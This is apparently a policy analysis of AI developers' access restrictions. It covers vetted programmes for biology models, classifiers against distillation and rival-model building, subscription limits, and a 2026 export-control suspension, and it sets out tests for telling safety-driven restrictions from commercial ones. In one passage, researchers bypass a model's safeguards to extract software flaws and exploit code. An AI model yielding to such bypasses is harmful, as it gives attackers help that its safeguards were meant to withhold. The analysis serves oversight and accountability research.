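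OpenAI judges applicants on three principles. The research must be legitimate and have a clear public benefit. The organisation must be well governed, including a process for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person accountable for safety. It must also keep its systems secure, give access only to people with an approved need, and be able to withdraw that access quickly.

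After approving a customer, OpenAI monitors for signs of weapons work and for activity that doesn't match the approved purpose. It uses automated classifiers and account information, and specialists review some of the riskier activity. OpenAI can then question the customer, or narrow or revoke its access.

OpenAI therefore mostly vets organisations and relies on them to vet their own staff. This is sensible because an employer knows its employees better than OpenAI could. But a scientist at a respectable firm who decides to do harm has already passed most of the checks, which is presumably why OpenAI asks about insider risk.

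### The first customers

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April as a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the research organisation Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. At first, only "qualified Enterprise customers" in the United States could access the model.

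OpenAI said it wanted the model to reach the organisations best placed to improve human health, while maintaining strong safeguards against biological misuse. Yunyun Wang, its life sciences product lead, similarly told reporters that the company limited the programme to get as much use as possible out of the model while reducing the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*.

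The test results in the announcement all concerned usefulness. One appears to come from the Dyno Therapeutics RNA task that Anthropic used in June to assess whether Mythos 5 could help with novel weapons. The best of GPT-Rosalind's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts for prediction and around the 84th for design. A gene-therapy company and an attacker might well want the same skill, so one company can advertise a high score on a task that another uses to assess risk.

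### A model trained not to refuse

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, in June. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI built it by further training GPT-5.5, its flagship model at the time, on life-science data. OpenAI also trained the new model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it was still supposed to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had none of the real-time blocking that OpenAI uses on its widely available flagship models, and OpenAI called vetted access its "primary safeguard".

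OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5.5, and judged it below Critical. OpenAI's framework therefore required adequate safeguards before release. The Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards plan and found that the plan sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, but the system card doesn't explain how the group weighed the missing monitors against the vetting.

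These were the biological results. GPT-5.5 Pro runs with roughly ten times the computing budget of the other two models.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Laboratory knowledge relevant to weapons | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
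| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Identifying which designed protein binds | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA that binds certain proteins | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

OpenAI wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on everything except virology. But it scored lower on three of the six tests, though two of those gaps amount to about one question each. The only large gain was on unpublished protocols, where it got about 14 more of the 156 questions right. OpenAI had set levels of concern for the last two tests. These were 50% on the protein task and, on the DNA task, beating a freely available design method 80% of the time. All three models were far below both levels.

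The gains on tests of usefulness are also modest. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on predicting how changes to a real laboratory protocol would affect the result, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. In medicinal chemistry, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 27.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 were about equally capable, so measured ability can't explain why OpenAI sold the first to everyone and the second only to vetted customers. They differed in the refusals and blocks that OpenAI had removed from GPT-Rosalind-5.5. An earlier evaluation still mattered. If OpenAI had judged GPT-5.5 to be below High, its framework would not have required these safeguards in biology, and scientists would have had less need for a version without them.

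The High classification also left OpenAI free to choose the safeguard. It could have given scientists the ordinary model with its usual blocks, which would probably have satisfied the framework but would have been hard to sell to a drug company whose daily work sets off the filters. OpenAI needed a safeguard because of the evaluation, but it chose vetting in good part because of what paying customers needed.

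Vetting can still be a good safeguard. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 million people use a public model whose filters stop 95% of harmful requests, and 10,000 vetted scientists use a version with no filters. If would-be attackers were equally common in both groups and behaved alike, 500 times as many harmful requests would get through on the public model. Vetting should also make attackers rarer. But a trained virologist can do much more with a good answer than a typical member of the public can, and monitoring after the fact cannot take the answer back.

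The advantage also shrinks as the programme grows. With a million vetted users instead of 10,000, the factor of 500 would fall to five. OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide in June and made access a regular product in September.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's programme gives vetted biologists the Mythos version of its latest model, which lacks the biology restrictions of the public Fable version. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and attributed the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gap is small, probably because few of the tasks touch restricted topics, and the safeguards would hinder a virologist's work far more.

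The programme grew slowly. On 27 August, more than two months after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic told biology and chemistry researchers that they would still be limited to its Opus-class models. It was setting up the programme with the US government and had just enrolled the first participants. In early September, Anthropic expected to open enrolment soon, and IntuitionLabs, a vendor's blog, described the programme as invite-only. Life-science researchers could apply by the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November.

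Anthropic did not fully control the timing. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a while, and the company restored access for a set of American organisations only after the government approved.

Anthropic is less clear than OpenAI about who qualifies. On its page for Mythos 5.2, it invites applications from "life sciences researchers" and describes the organisations it accepts as vetted, but lists no criteria comparable to OpenAI's three principles. An outsider can't use the page to predict whether Anthropic would accept a particular laboratory, or to check whether it treats a large drug company and a small charity alike.

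### Features that would also suit a sales department

Several features of GPT-Rosalind's launch are typical of a new business product. OpenAI started in one country, named well-known customers and brought in the consultancies McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain to help organisations find uses for the model. During the preview, using the model did not consume a customer's credits or tokens, according to CFOtech UK. Published prices took effect on 5 October. OpenAI's *Rosalind* calls the name the company's "life sciences brand" and invites researchers to talk to its team. Anyone can use the accompanying research software, Rosalind Workbench, without access to the restricted model. This open access introduces more scientists to the product but is not a safeguard.

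Some of these choices could also serve safety. An American company probably finds it easier to check American applicants, and a large drug company is likely to have the compliance staff and security that the rules require. But OpenAI lifted the US-only limit in the same month that it released a model trained to refuse less. It may have learned by then that its vetting worked, or it may just have finished the first stage of a normal launch, so the limit is weak evidence either way.

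Rules that cost the company sales are more informative. OpenAI lets approved organisations use GPT-Rosalind through its API for internal work only, so a biotech company can't build the model into something it sells. This restriction would be odd for an ordinary product, since customers who resell a model bring in a lot of business. It makes sense if OpenAI is worried that unvetted people would reach the model through another company's app.

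Anthropic requires users of its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Drug companies guard their unpublished compounds closely, so this is likely to deter some of them. Anthropic plans a system that will run the monitoring on data stored with the customer. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers who already had an exemption can keep it, but the exemption doesn't extend to life scientists.

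OpenAI's tiers fit a safety purpose much better than a commercial one, because customers can't move up by paying. The "Discovery" tier covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, while the "Research" tier covers frontier biology and requires a further review. Customers in both tiers pay the same rates for Rosalind 5.5, whereas in ordinary software the higher tier costs more. The tiers differ in their safeguards, with stricter monitoring for Discovery.

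The newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available only to a limited set of organisations in the Research tier. In September, OpenAI had promised that all eligible organisations would keep getting new Rosalind models as they came out. Withholding one from paying customers is costly, so OpenAI may well have become more worried about what the model could do. But it could also be short of computing capacity, and the help page doesn't give a test result as the reason.

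OpenAI also gives some access away. It launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May, as Buntz reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (2026). The programme sponsors vetted developers who build defences against biological threats. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, among the first participants. At the same time, OpenAI extended access to selected American government bodies and allied partners, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Sponsorship brings in no immediate revenue and fits OpenAI's stated wish to give defenders an advantage. It is also good publicity and builds relationships with governments that might later become customers.

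Anthropic has a further commercial interest because it does biology itself. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed to Reuters that it has its own laboratory for physical experiments (*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*, Ya Libnan, 2026). A company with ambitions in drug science could gain from having the unrestricted model while other biologists wait for it. There is no evidence that this interest influenced the restrictions, and a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic also opened the programme to outside applicants within two months of the story, which a company protecting a head start would have had reason to delay.

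### Whether a small laboratory can qualify

A five-person university laboratory with a good record should be able to join the programmes if they exist to keep out people with bad intentions. But if they exist mainly to sell to large companies, OpenAI would probably turn it away, or at least decide that admitting it wasn't worth the effort.

In April such a laboratory had little chance of getting GPT-Rosalind on its own, because OpenAI accepted only Enterprise customers. Now, under the Rosalind Academic Plan, the head of a laboratory at an American university can apply even if the university has no Enterprise agreement, and the offer includes free seats. Each laboratory needs its own approval, and a university email address is not enough. Members can use the model in OpenAI's apps but not through its API, which limits large automated analyses.

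The academic plan also weakens the argument that OpenAI needed to start with Enterprise customers for security reasons. It is based on the company's Business product and doesn't automatically include the Enterprise product's privacy and security arrangements. OpenAI evidently thinks it can vet and monitor a small laboratory without them, though it may have needed a few months to work out how.

A small laboratory outside the United States has fewer options. It can apply under a Business or Enterprise agreement, or to Rosalind Biodefense if its project is defensive, since that programme accepts academic and nonprofit applicants from anywhere. An independent charity with three employees might be as trustworthy as a university but lack the misconduct procedure and accountable safety officer that a university usually has.

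Small laboratories can easily get Claude from Anthropic, but not necessarily its restricted biology capabilities. In August the company offered 10,000 free or discounted seats to scientists at academic and nonprofit institutions worldwide. *Claude Team plan for scientists* sets a minimum of one seat, but when the plan launched, biologists on it were still limited to the Opus models. Anthropic also ran a grant scheme for rare disease research, open until 2 August. Applicants might get exemptions if their projects triggered the biology classifiers, so the company was willing to consider relaxing safeguards for small groups, at least on its publicly available models.

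Small laboratories can therefore apply to both companies' programmes, but they may not be accepted. Acceptance rates for different kinds of applicant would help to show whether small laboratories get in, but neither company gives them on its programme pages.

### The programmes themselves go largely untested

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it published figures on how well its biology filter caught harmful answers, and outside testers attacked the safeguards in four rounds. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card has no comparable evidence for vetting, even though that was the main safeguard. It doesn't report how many applicants OpenAI turned away, whether anyone tested the process with a fake company, or how much misuse the monitoring would catch and how quickly.

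GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) describes this problem as more general. It finds that biological evaluations have largely focused on standard public deployment and given less consistent attention to trusted access, even though trusted access may materially change the risk. The EU's rules leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, so a regulator may have trouble judging whether a trusted access programme's safeguards still work once the programme is running.

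GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritises five. Under those five, developers should evaluate the biological risks of their trusted access programmes. They should monitor models after release, with set procedures for escalating concerns and reporting incidents. They should also publish tests of how well their safeguards resist misuse, link each capability threshold to a named response, and report uplift in a standard format. Some of the nine would need new guidance from the EU's AI Office or a revision of the Code of Practice.

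Evaluating a trusted access programme would require different tests from the ones OpenAI ran. Testers could apply under a false identity, or send suspicious requests from inside an approved organisation and measure how long OpenAI takes to notice. They could also run an uplift trial with experts. The people who pass OpenAI's vetting are mostly trained scientists, so the danger they could pose is closer to the Critical threshold than to High, because Critical covers help to experts. OpenAI judged GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to be below Critical from automated tests alone, and its system card reports no trial in which scientists used the model.

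The link between evaluations and access would be easier to check if the framework named a response for each threshold. At present, OpenAI's staff decide whether vetting without real-time blocking is adequate. If the framework specified in advance which safeguards OpenAI may drop for vetted users, and how strict the vetting must be, an outsider could compare the rule with what the company did. OpenAI would have less freedom to adapt the safeguards to each customer, which is probably one reason it hasn't written such a rule.

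## Telling safety restrictions from commercial and other ones

Within a month of releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had restricted it in several ways that its biological and cyber tests cannot explain. It planned to drop the model from subscriptions because it was short of computing power, and it weakened the model's answers to people who seemed to be building rival models. Three days after the launch, a government order led the company to switch the model off. Counting all of these as results of dangerous-capability evaluations would greatly overstate how much evaluations drive restrictions.

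### Limits for lack of capacity

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and included it in paid subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits. Anthropic said it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict, and that it would restore the model as a standard part of subscriptions once it had enough capacity. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day.

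This plan was unrelated to the model's danger. Subscribers and pay-as-you-go customers used the same model behind the same classifiers, and an attacker who lost access on 23 June could have got it back by paying.

The government's order disrupted the plan. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, then extended the offer several times. On 20 July, it made Fable 5 a permanent part of its more expensive plans, with the same limit, and gave subscribers on the cheaper plans a one-time $100 credit. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that the company blamed unexpectedly high demand for the staggered launch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the same division between plans applies to Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

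Competition probably explains why Anthropic kept Fable 5 in any subscription. Willison (2026) argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* also gave competition as the likely reason. It added that a bonus period ended on the same day, which cut the overall allowance by a third. The amount subscribers could spend on Fable 5 each week fell by the same proportion.

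A rival's launch in July seems to have led to looser subscription limits, which gives some idea of how a commercial restriction behaves. But Anthropic had made its cyber classifier stricter at the start of that month and did not ease the biology classifier until August. If all three restrictions had the same commercial cause, they would probably have loosened together.

### Classifiers against copying and rival models

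Two of Fable 5's new classifiers concern competitors. One screens for distillation, in which someone trains a model on answers collected in bulk from another. When it detects an attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said it had previously caught large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries. Such a copy could be nearly as capable as the original but have none of its safeguards.

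This is a good safety argument, since blocking dangerous biology questions achieves little if anyone can copy the model and remove the block. But a copy would also let a rival sell something like Fable 5 without paying for the research. Every successful copy harms both the public and Anthropic's business, so the requests that the classifier blocks can't show which harm Anthropic meant to prevent.

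The other classifier detects requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that run the first and largest stage of training, or designing specialised chips. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up developers whose models would pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the classifier was meant to stop people who would ignore the terms.

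Anthropic's evaluations only loosely support this restriction. In the same document, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers. That is compatible with the restriction, because a model that can't replace researchers can still save them a lot of time. But Anthropic did not name a level of ability at which it would start to restrict such help.

The restriction also left Anthropic free to use the model for its own research. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that the leading company would keep advancing the frontier while holding others back, which would increase the imbalance of power. If Anthropic is worried about the overall pace of AI development, restricting only outsiders addresses at most part of that worry. Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than other companies', but those companies could also claim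 that their safeguards are better.

At first, Anthropic did not intend to tell users when this happened. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would keep responding, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making a small change to its parameters. A user could therefore get a deliberately weakened answer and mistake it for the best the model could produce. Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

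Researchers noticed the policy within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to list its shares just over a week earlier. A company about to go public has good reason to protect its lead, but also to avoid angering its customers.

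Anthropic apologised the day after the launch, and that week it began sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a visible notice. In the statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against users probing for its limits, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. This is a plausible reason for the secrecy that doesn't involve competition. It also implies that the visible version would block more harmless requests, as Anthropic warned users to expect. Public anger had changed how the restriction worked, and probably how much it covered, without any new test.

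The revised system card still has a heading that refers to "competitive use safeguards". This is only slight evidence of a commercial motive, because the phrase may describe the use that the terms of service prohibit.

### The June suspension under export controls

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Technically, it required a licence for each export, and the Commerce Department counted giving a foreigner access as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

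Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and also trains its own. The researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to these concerns.

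Anthropic tested the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker could have got everything the report revealed elsewhere. The government could still reasonably have worried that a method that got past the safeguards once might later give access to something more dangerous.

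The government's reasons are hard to judge because, as Just Security noted, it had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Other government departments had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said they did not need to.

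Nobody could have predicted the order from published rules. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had apparently never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Its export-control bureau had said in three published opinions that remote access to software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about this new use of his powers (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

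Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. This brought back the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (the risks of the models reaching people who should not have them), according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was back on 1 July.

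Between the order and the withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Outsiders can't tell whether the classifier or the promises did more to end the suspension. According to Anthropic, government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the Amazon report was a weak reason to force the model offline.

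Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun to draft a common scale for rating how severe such bypasses are. The scale would score how much ability a bypass unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale would let governments and developers decide in advance how severe a bypass must be before anyone withdraws a model.

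OpenAI came under similar pressure when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had asked a developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had to approve each customer, and only about 20 partners got the model at first (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. In July the White House cleared the model after technical tests, and OpenAI prepared to release it on 9 July (Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026)).

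The government chose the restriction, though from the outside that preview looked just like a company restricting a model after alarming cyber results. OpenAI's tests may have played some part, because OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do. Later restrictions that developers call voluntary may also be partly a response to the events of June. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme.

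### Seven tests

Seven questions can help an outsider tell whether a restriction depends on an evaluation or has another cause, though the answer to each can wrongly suggest either conclusion.

One test is whether the developer published a rule requiring the restriction before it had the evaluation result, since such a rule is hard to invent afterwards as an excuse. But companies also publish commercial rules. Anthropic's terms of service banned the development of competing models long before the classifier enforced the ban, and a safety framework could equally require something the company already wanted to do. A sincere safety decision will also fail this test if the danger is new. Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, and waiting to write one would not have made anyone safer.

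One test is whether the evaluation result came before the decision to restrict access, since a result cannot have caused a decision that the company had already made. However, developers test nearly every major model before release, so some worrying result will usually precede a restriction that the company imposed for other reasons. The test also counts against companies that prepare early, as Anthropic did with the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It is more useful to check whether the result came before the last date on which the company could still have changed its mind.

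A safety restriction should cover the subject in which tests found a danger and leave others open, so a danger in virology should not restrict tax advice. A commercial restriction could also meet this test if a company restricts a field that it hopes to sell separately. GPT-Rosalind shows this overlap in biology, which is both the dangerous subject and the one that drug companies pay for. A restriction made for safety can fail the test because precise safeguards take longer to make. Fable 5 would not explain a blood test at launch, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from novelists as well as hackers.

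A large sacrifice of revenue is among the better signs that a restriction is about safety, because companies rarely lose money just to look careful. But the sacrifice is easy to misjudge. A company short of chips loses nothing by turning away customers it could not have served. A company may also accept a small loss to protect a much larger income. If help with building rival models accounts for 0.03% of traffic, Anthropic could refuse all of it and come out ahead by slowing even one competitor. Conversely, good safety measures may cost very little, as the narrow classifiers on Opus 4 did.

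One way to tell whether a restriction is about safety is to check whether stronger results on dangerous-capability evaluations bring stricter limits. This comparison works best within one company, where the attitude to risk is roughly constant. But the most capable models also tend to be the most expensive to run, so a shortage of chips produces the same pattern. For example, Anthropic's subscribers can use only half of their allowance on Fable, its strongest public line. A decision made for safety can also fail this test when safeguards improve faster than capabilities. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April but sold a slightly stronger model to the public in June because it had built better classifiers in the meantime.

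The condition for ending a restriction can help distinguish safety restrictions from others. The stated condition was more capacity for the subscription limits and safeguards good enough for general use for Mythos Preview. But a company that judges its own safety condition can declare it met on the day a competitor launches. A safety restriction can also end for what looks like a competitive reason, because once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, a company protects few people by continuing to restrict its own.

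The cyber limits on Fable show how hard it can be to tell why a restriction was lifted. Fable 5.1, released in September, is allowed to look for software flaws but not to write exploits for them, and Anthropic says its newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because of this change. Most of what Amazon's researchers had tricked Fable 5 into doing in June was therefore available to ordinary users three months later. That fits Anthropic's view that the requests were never very dangerous, but it would equally fit a decision to loosen the limits because they annoyed programmers.

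Choosing users by vetting rather than by payment can suggest that a restriction is meant for safety, because payment reveals little about a person's intentions and a company worried about misuse should look at who its customers are. But sellers of expensive business software also check their customers, as OpenAI's programme for biologists illustrates. A high price can also be a crude safeguard, as it may have been for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, since it keeps the number of users small enough to monitor and leaves a record of who paid. Many classifiers apply to everyone, so the distinction between vetting and payment is relevant to them only when a company grants exemptions.

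### The tests applied

A "yes" in the table favours a safety explanation. The last row describes the government's decision, because Anthropic had no real choice.

| Restriction | Rule predicted it | Result came first | Subject matches | Revenue given up | Stricter with stronger results | Safety condition ends it | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
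| ChatGPT agent | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little | Unclear | Unclear | Planned |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Mythos Preview | No | Probably | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5: biology | No | Unclear | Partly | Some | Mixed | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mixed | No | Unclear | Yes, plus payment |
| Fable 5: building rivals | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Little | Unclear | Unclear | No |
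| Fable 5: subscriptions | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| June suspension | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The subscription limits fail every test except the one for whether restrictions tighten as evaluation results get stronger, and they pass that one only because stronger models use more computing power. This supports the tests, because Anthropic openly gave capacity as its reason for the limits, which leaves little doubt that they are not safety restrictions.

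Opus 4 best supports the safety explanation, although the restriction cost Anthropic little. By contrast, no rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, but doing so may have cost a great deal, depending on how many chips the company had to spare. Opus 4 would therefore look weaker if one counted only money, as would Mythos Preview if one counted only rules.

Of the restrictions that a developer justified on safety grounds, the one on building rival models has the least support. The only published rule that predicted it was commercial, and the restriction's row in the table has no clear "yes". Anthropic's concern about careless competitors may be sincere, but a company that only wanted to slow its competitors would have done much the same.

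Several facts about the June suspension fit a safety restriction but aren't evidence of Anthropic's motives. For instance, the company lost revenue, but only because the government left it no practical alternative. The relevant result was Amazon's discovery of a hole in the safeguards, rather than a dangerous-capability evaluation. Such evaluations probably mattered indirectly, since the government would have had less reason to worry about a bypass if Mythos 5 had been poor at hacking.

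### Why the answers cannot simply be added up

Counting the favourable answers in each row can mislead, because some are stronger evidence than others and some partly repeat each other. The example below uses Bayes' rule, with invented numbers, to show how much this matters.

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a restriction depended on an evaluation, meaning that the company would not have imposed it after a reassuring result. She starts with odds of 1 to 1. She then learns that the company gave up a lot of revenue, and estimates that this is three times as likely if the restriction depended on the evaluation as if it didn't. Multiplying her odds by this likelihood ratio of 3 gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

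Next she finds that the restriction covers only the subject in which the test found danger. If this second sign has a likelihood ratio of 2 and is independent of the first, the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

Suppose instead that her second piece of evidence was a news story about the lost revenue, based on the company's own announcement. Once she knows about the announcement, she would expect such a story whatever the company's motive, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 3 to 1 and the probability at 75%. If the reporter had checked the loss against the company's accounts, the story would add evidence, and the probability would rise above 75%.

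Most overlap between signs is less obvious. Opus 4 gets a "yes" for the published rule, the matching subject and the vetted exemptions, but all three came from the same policy and the safeguards built to satisfy it. Together they are stronger evidence than one sign but weaker than three independent ones. For Mythos Preview, the choice of partners and the promise to release a filtered version later also overlap, because both were parts of one plan.

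The starting odds also matter. A sceptic who began at 1 to 4 would multiply by the same 6 and reach 6 to 4, or 60%. Further evidence could also lower the odds. If the company lifted the restriction a week after a rival's launch, and this was three times as likely under a commercial explanation, the odds of 6 to 1 would fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. Nobody knows the ratios for any of the cases in the table, so the method is mainly useful for showing when two reasons are really the same reason.

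### When the motives coincide

The calculation tests whether the restriction depended on the evaluation, not whether the company cared about safety. A company may have two reasons for a restriction, each sufficient on its own. It would then have imposed the restriction even after a reassuring test, however sincere its concern about danger. In other cases, neither reason is sufficient on its own. A company might be willing to inconvenience biologists for a while if the tests are worrying and the safeguards aren't ready, but not if only one of these is true. The restriction then depends on both the evaluation and the launch schedule.

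Safety and commercial motives for restricting access often coincide because the same facts produce both. A very capable model is more dangerous, more expensive to run and more valuable to competitors, and limiting access addresses all three problems. Vetting users reassures regulators and also gives sales staff a list of serious customers. Even a company that cared only about profit would not want its product used in an attack, so a safety restriction can be commercially useful without being a pretext.

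Better records would settle many of these cases. The most useful record would be a dated decision memo, written before the announcement, that listed the options, the evidence for each, and what the company would have done if the results had been different. For Fable 5, such a memo could show when Anthropic decided to block most of biology and whether the exercises with biologists changed anyone's mind. For the classifier against building rivals, it could show whether anyone proposed an exception for developers with good safeguards, which a company worried only about safety should at least have considered.

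The company could also give an outside party its test results, along with its intended response to each possible outcome, before it starts planning the launch or sets a release date or price. This would be awkward in practice, because developers test early versions throughout training and plan launches at the same time. But they could do it for one or two decisive tests, and record any later change with the reason for it.

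Commercial records matter as much as safety records. Forecasts of computing capacity from early 2026 would help show whether Anthropic could have served Mythos Preview to the public, and revenue estimates would show how much revenue it thought it was giving up by restricting access. A memo that mentioned only biological risk would look much less convincing if the company had also forecast that it was about to run out of chips. For the June suspension, the missing records are the government's, especially whatever evaluation Kessler had in mind and the date it was completed.

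A company that expects an audit can write its memos with the auditor in mind, so an outside audit would have to cover drafts, messages and interviews as well as finished documents. The auditor would need access to the safety team's files and the business plans. Even then, some cases would remain unresolved, because executives who approved a restriction for both safety and commercial reasons may not know whether either reason alone would have been enough.
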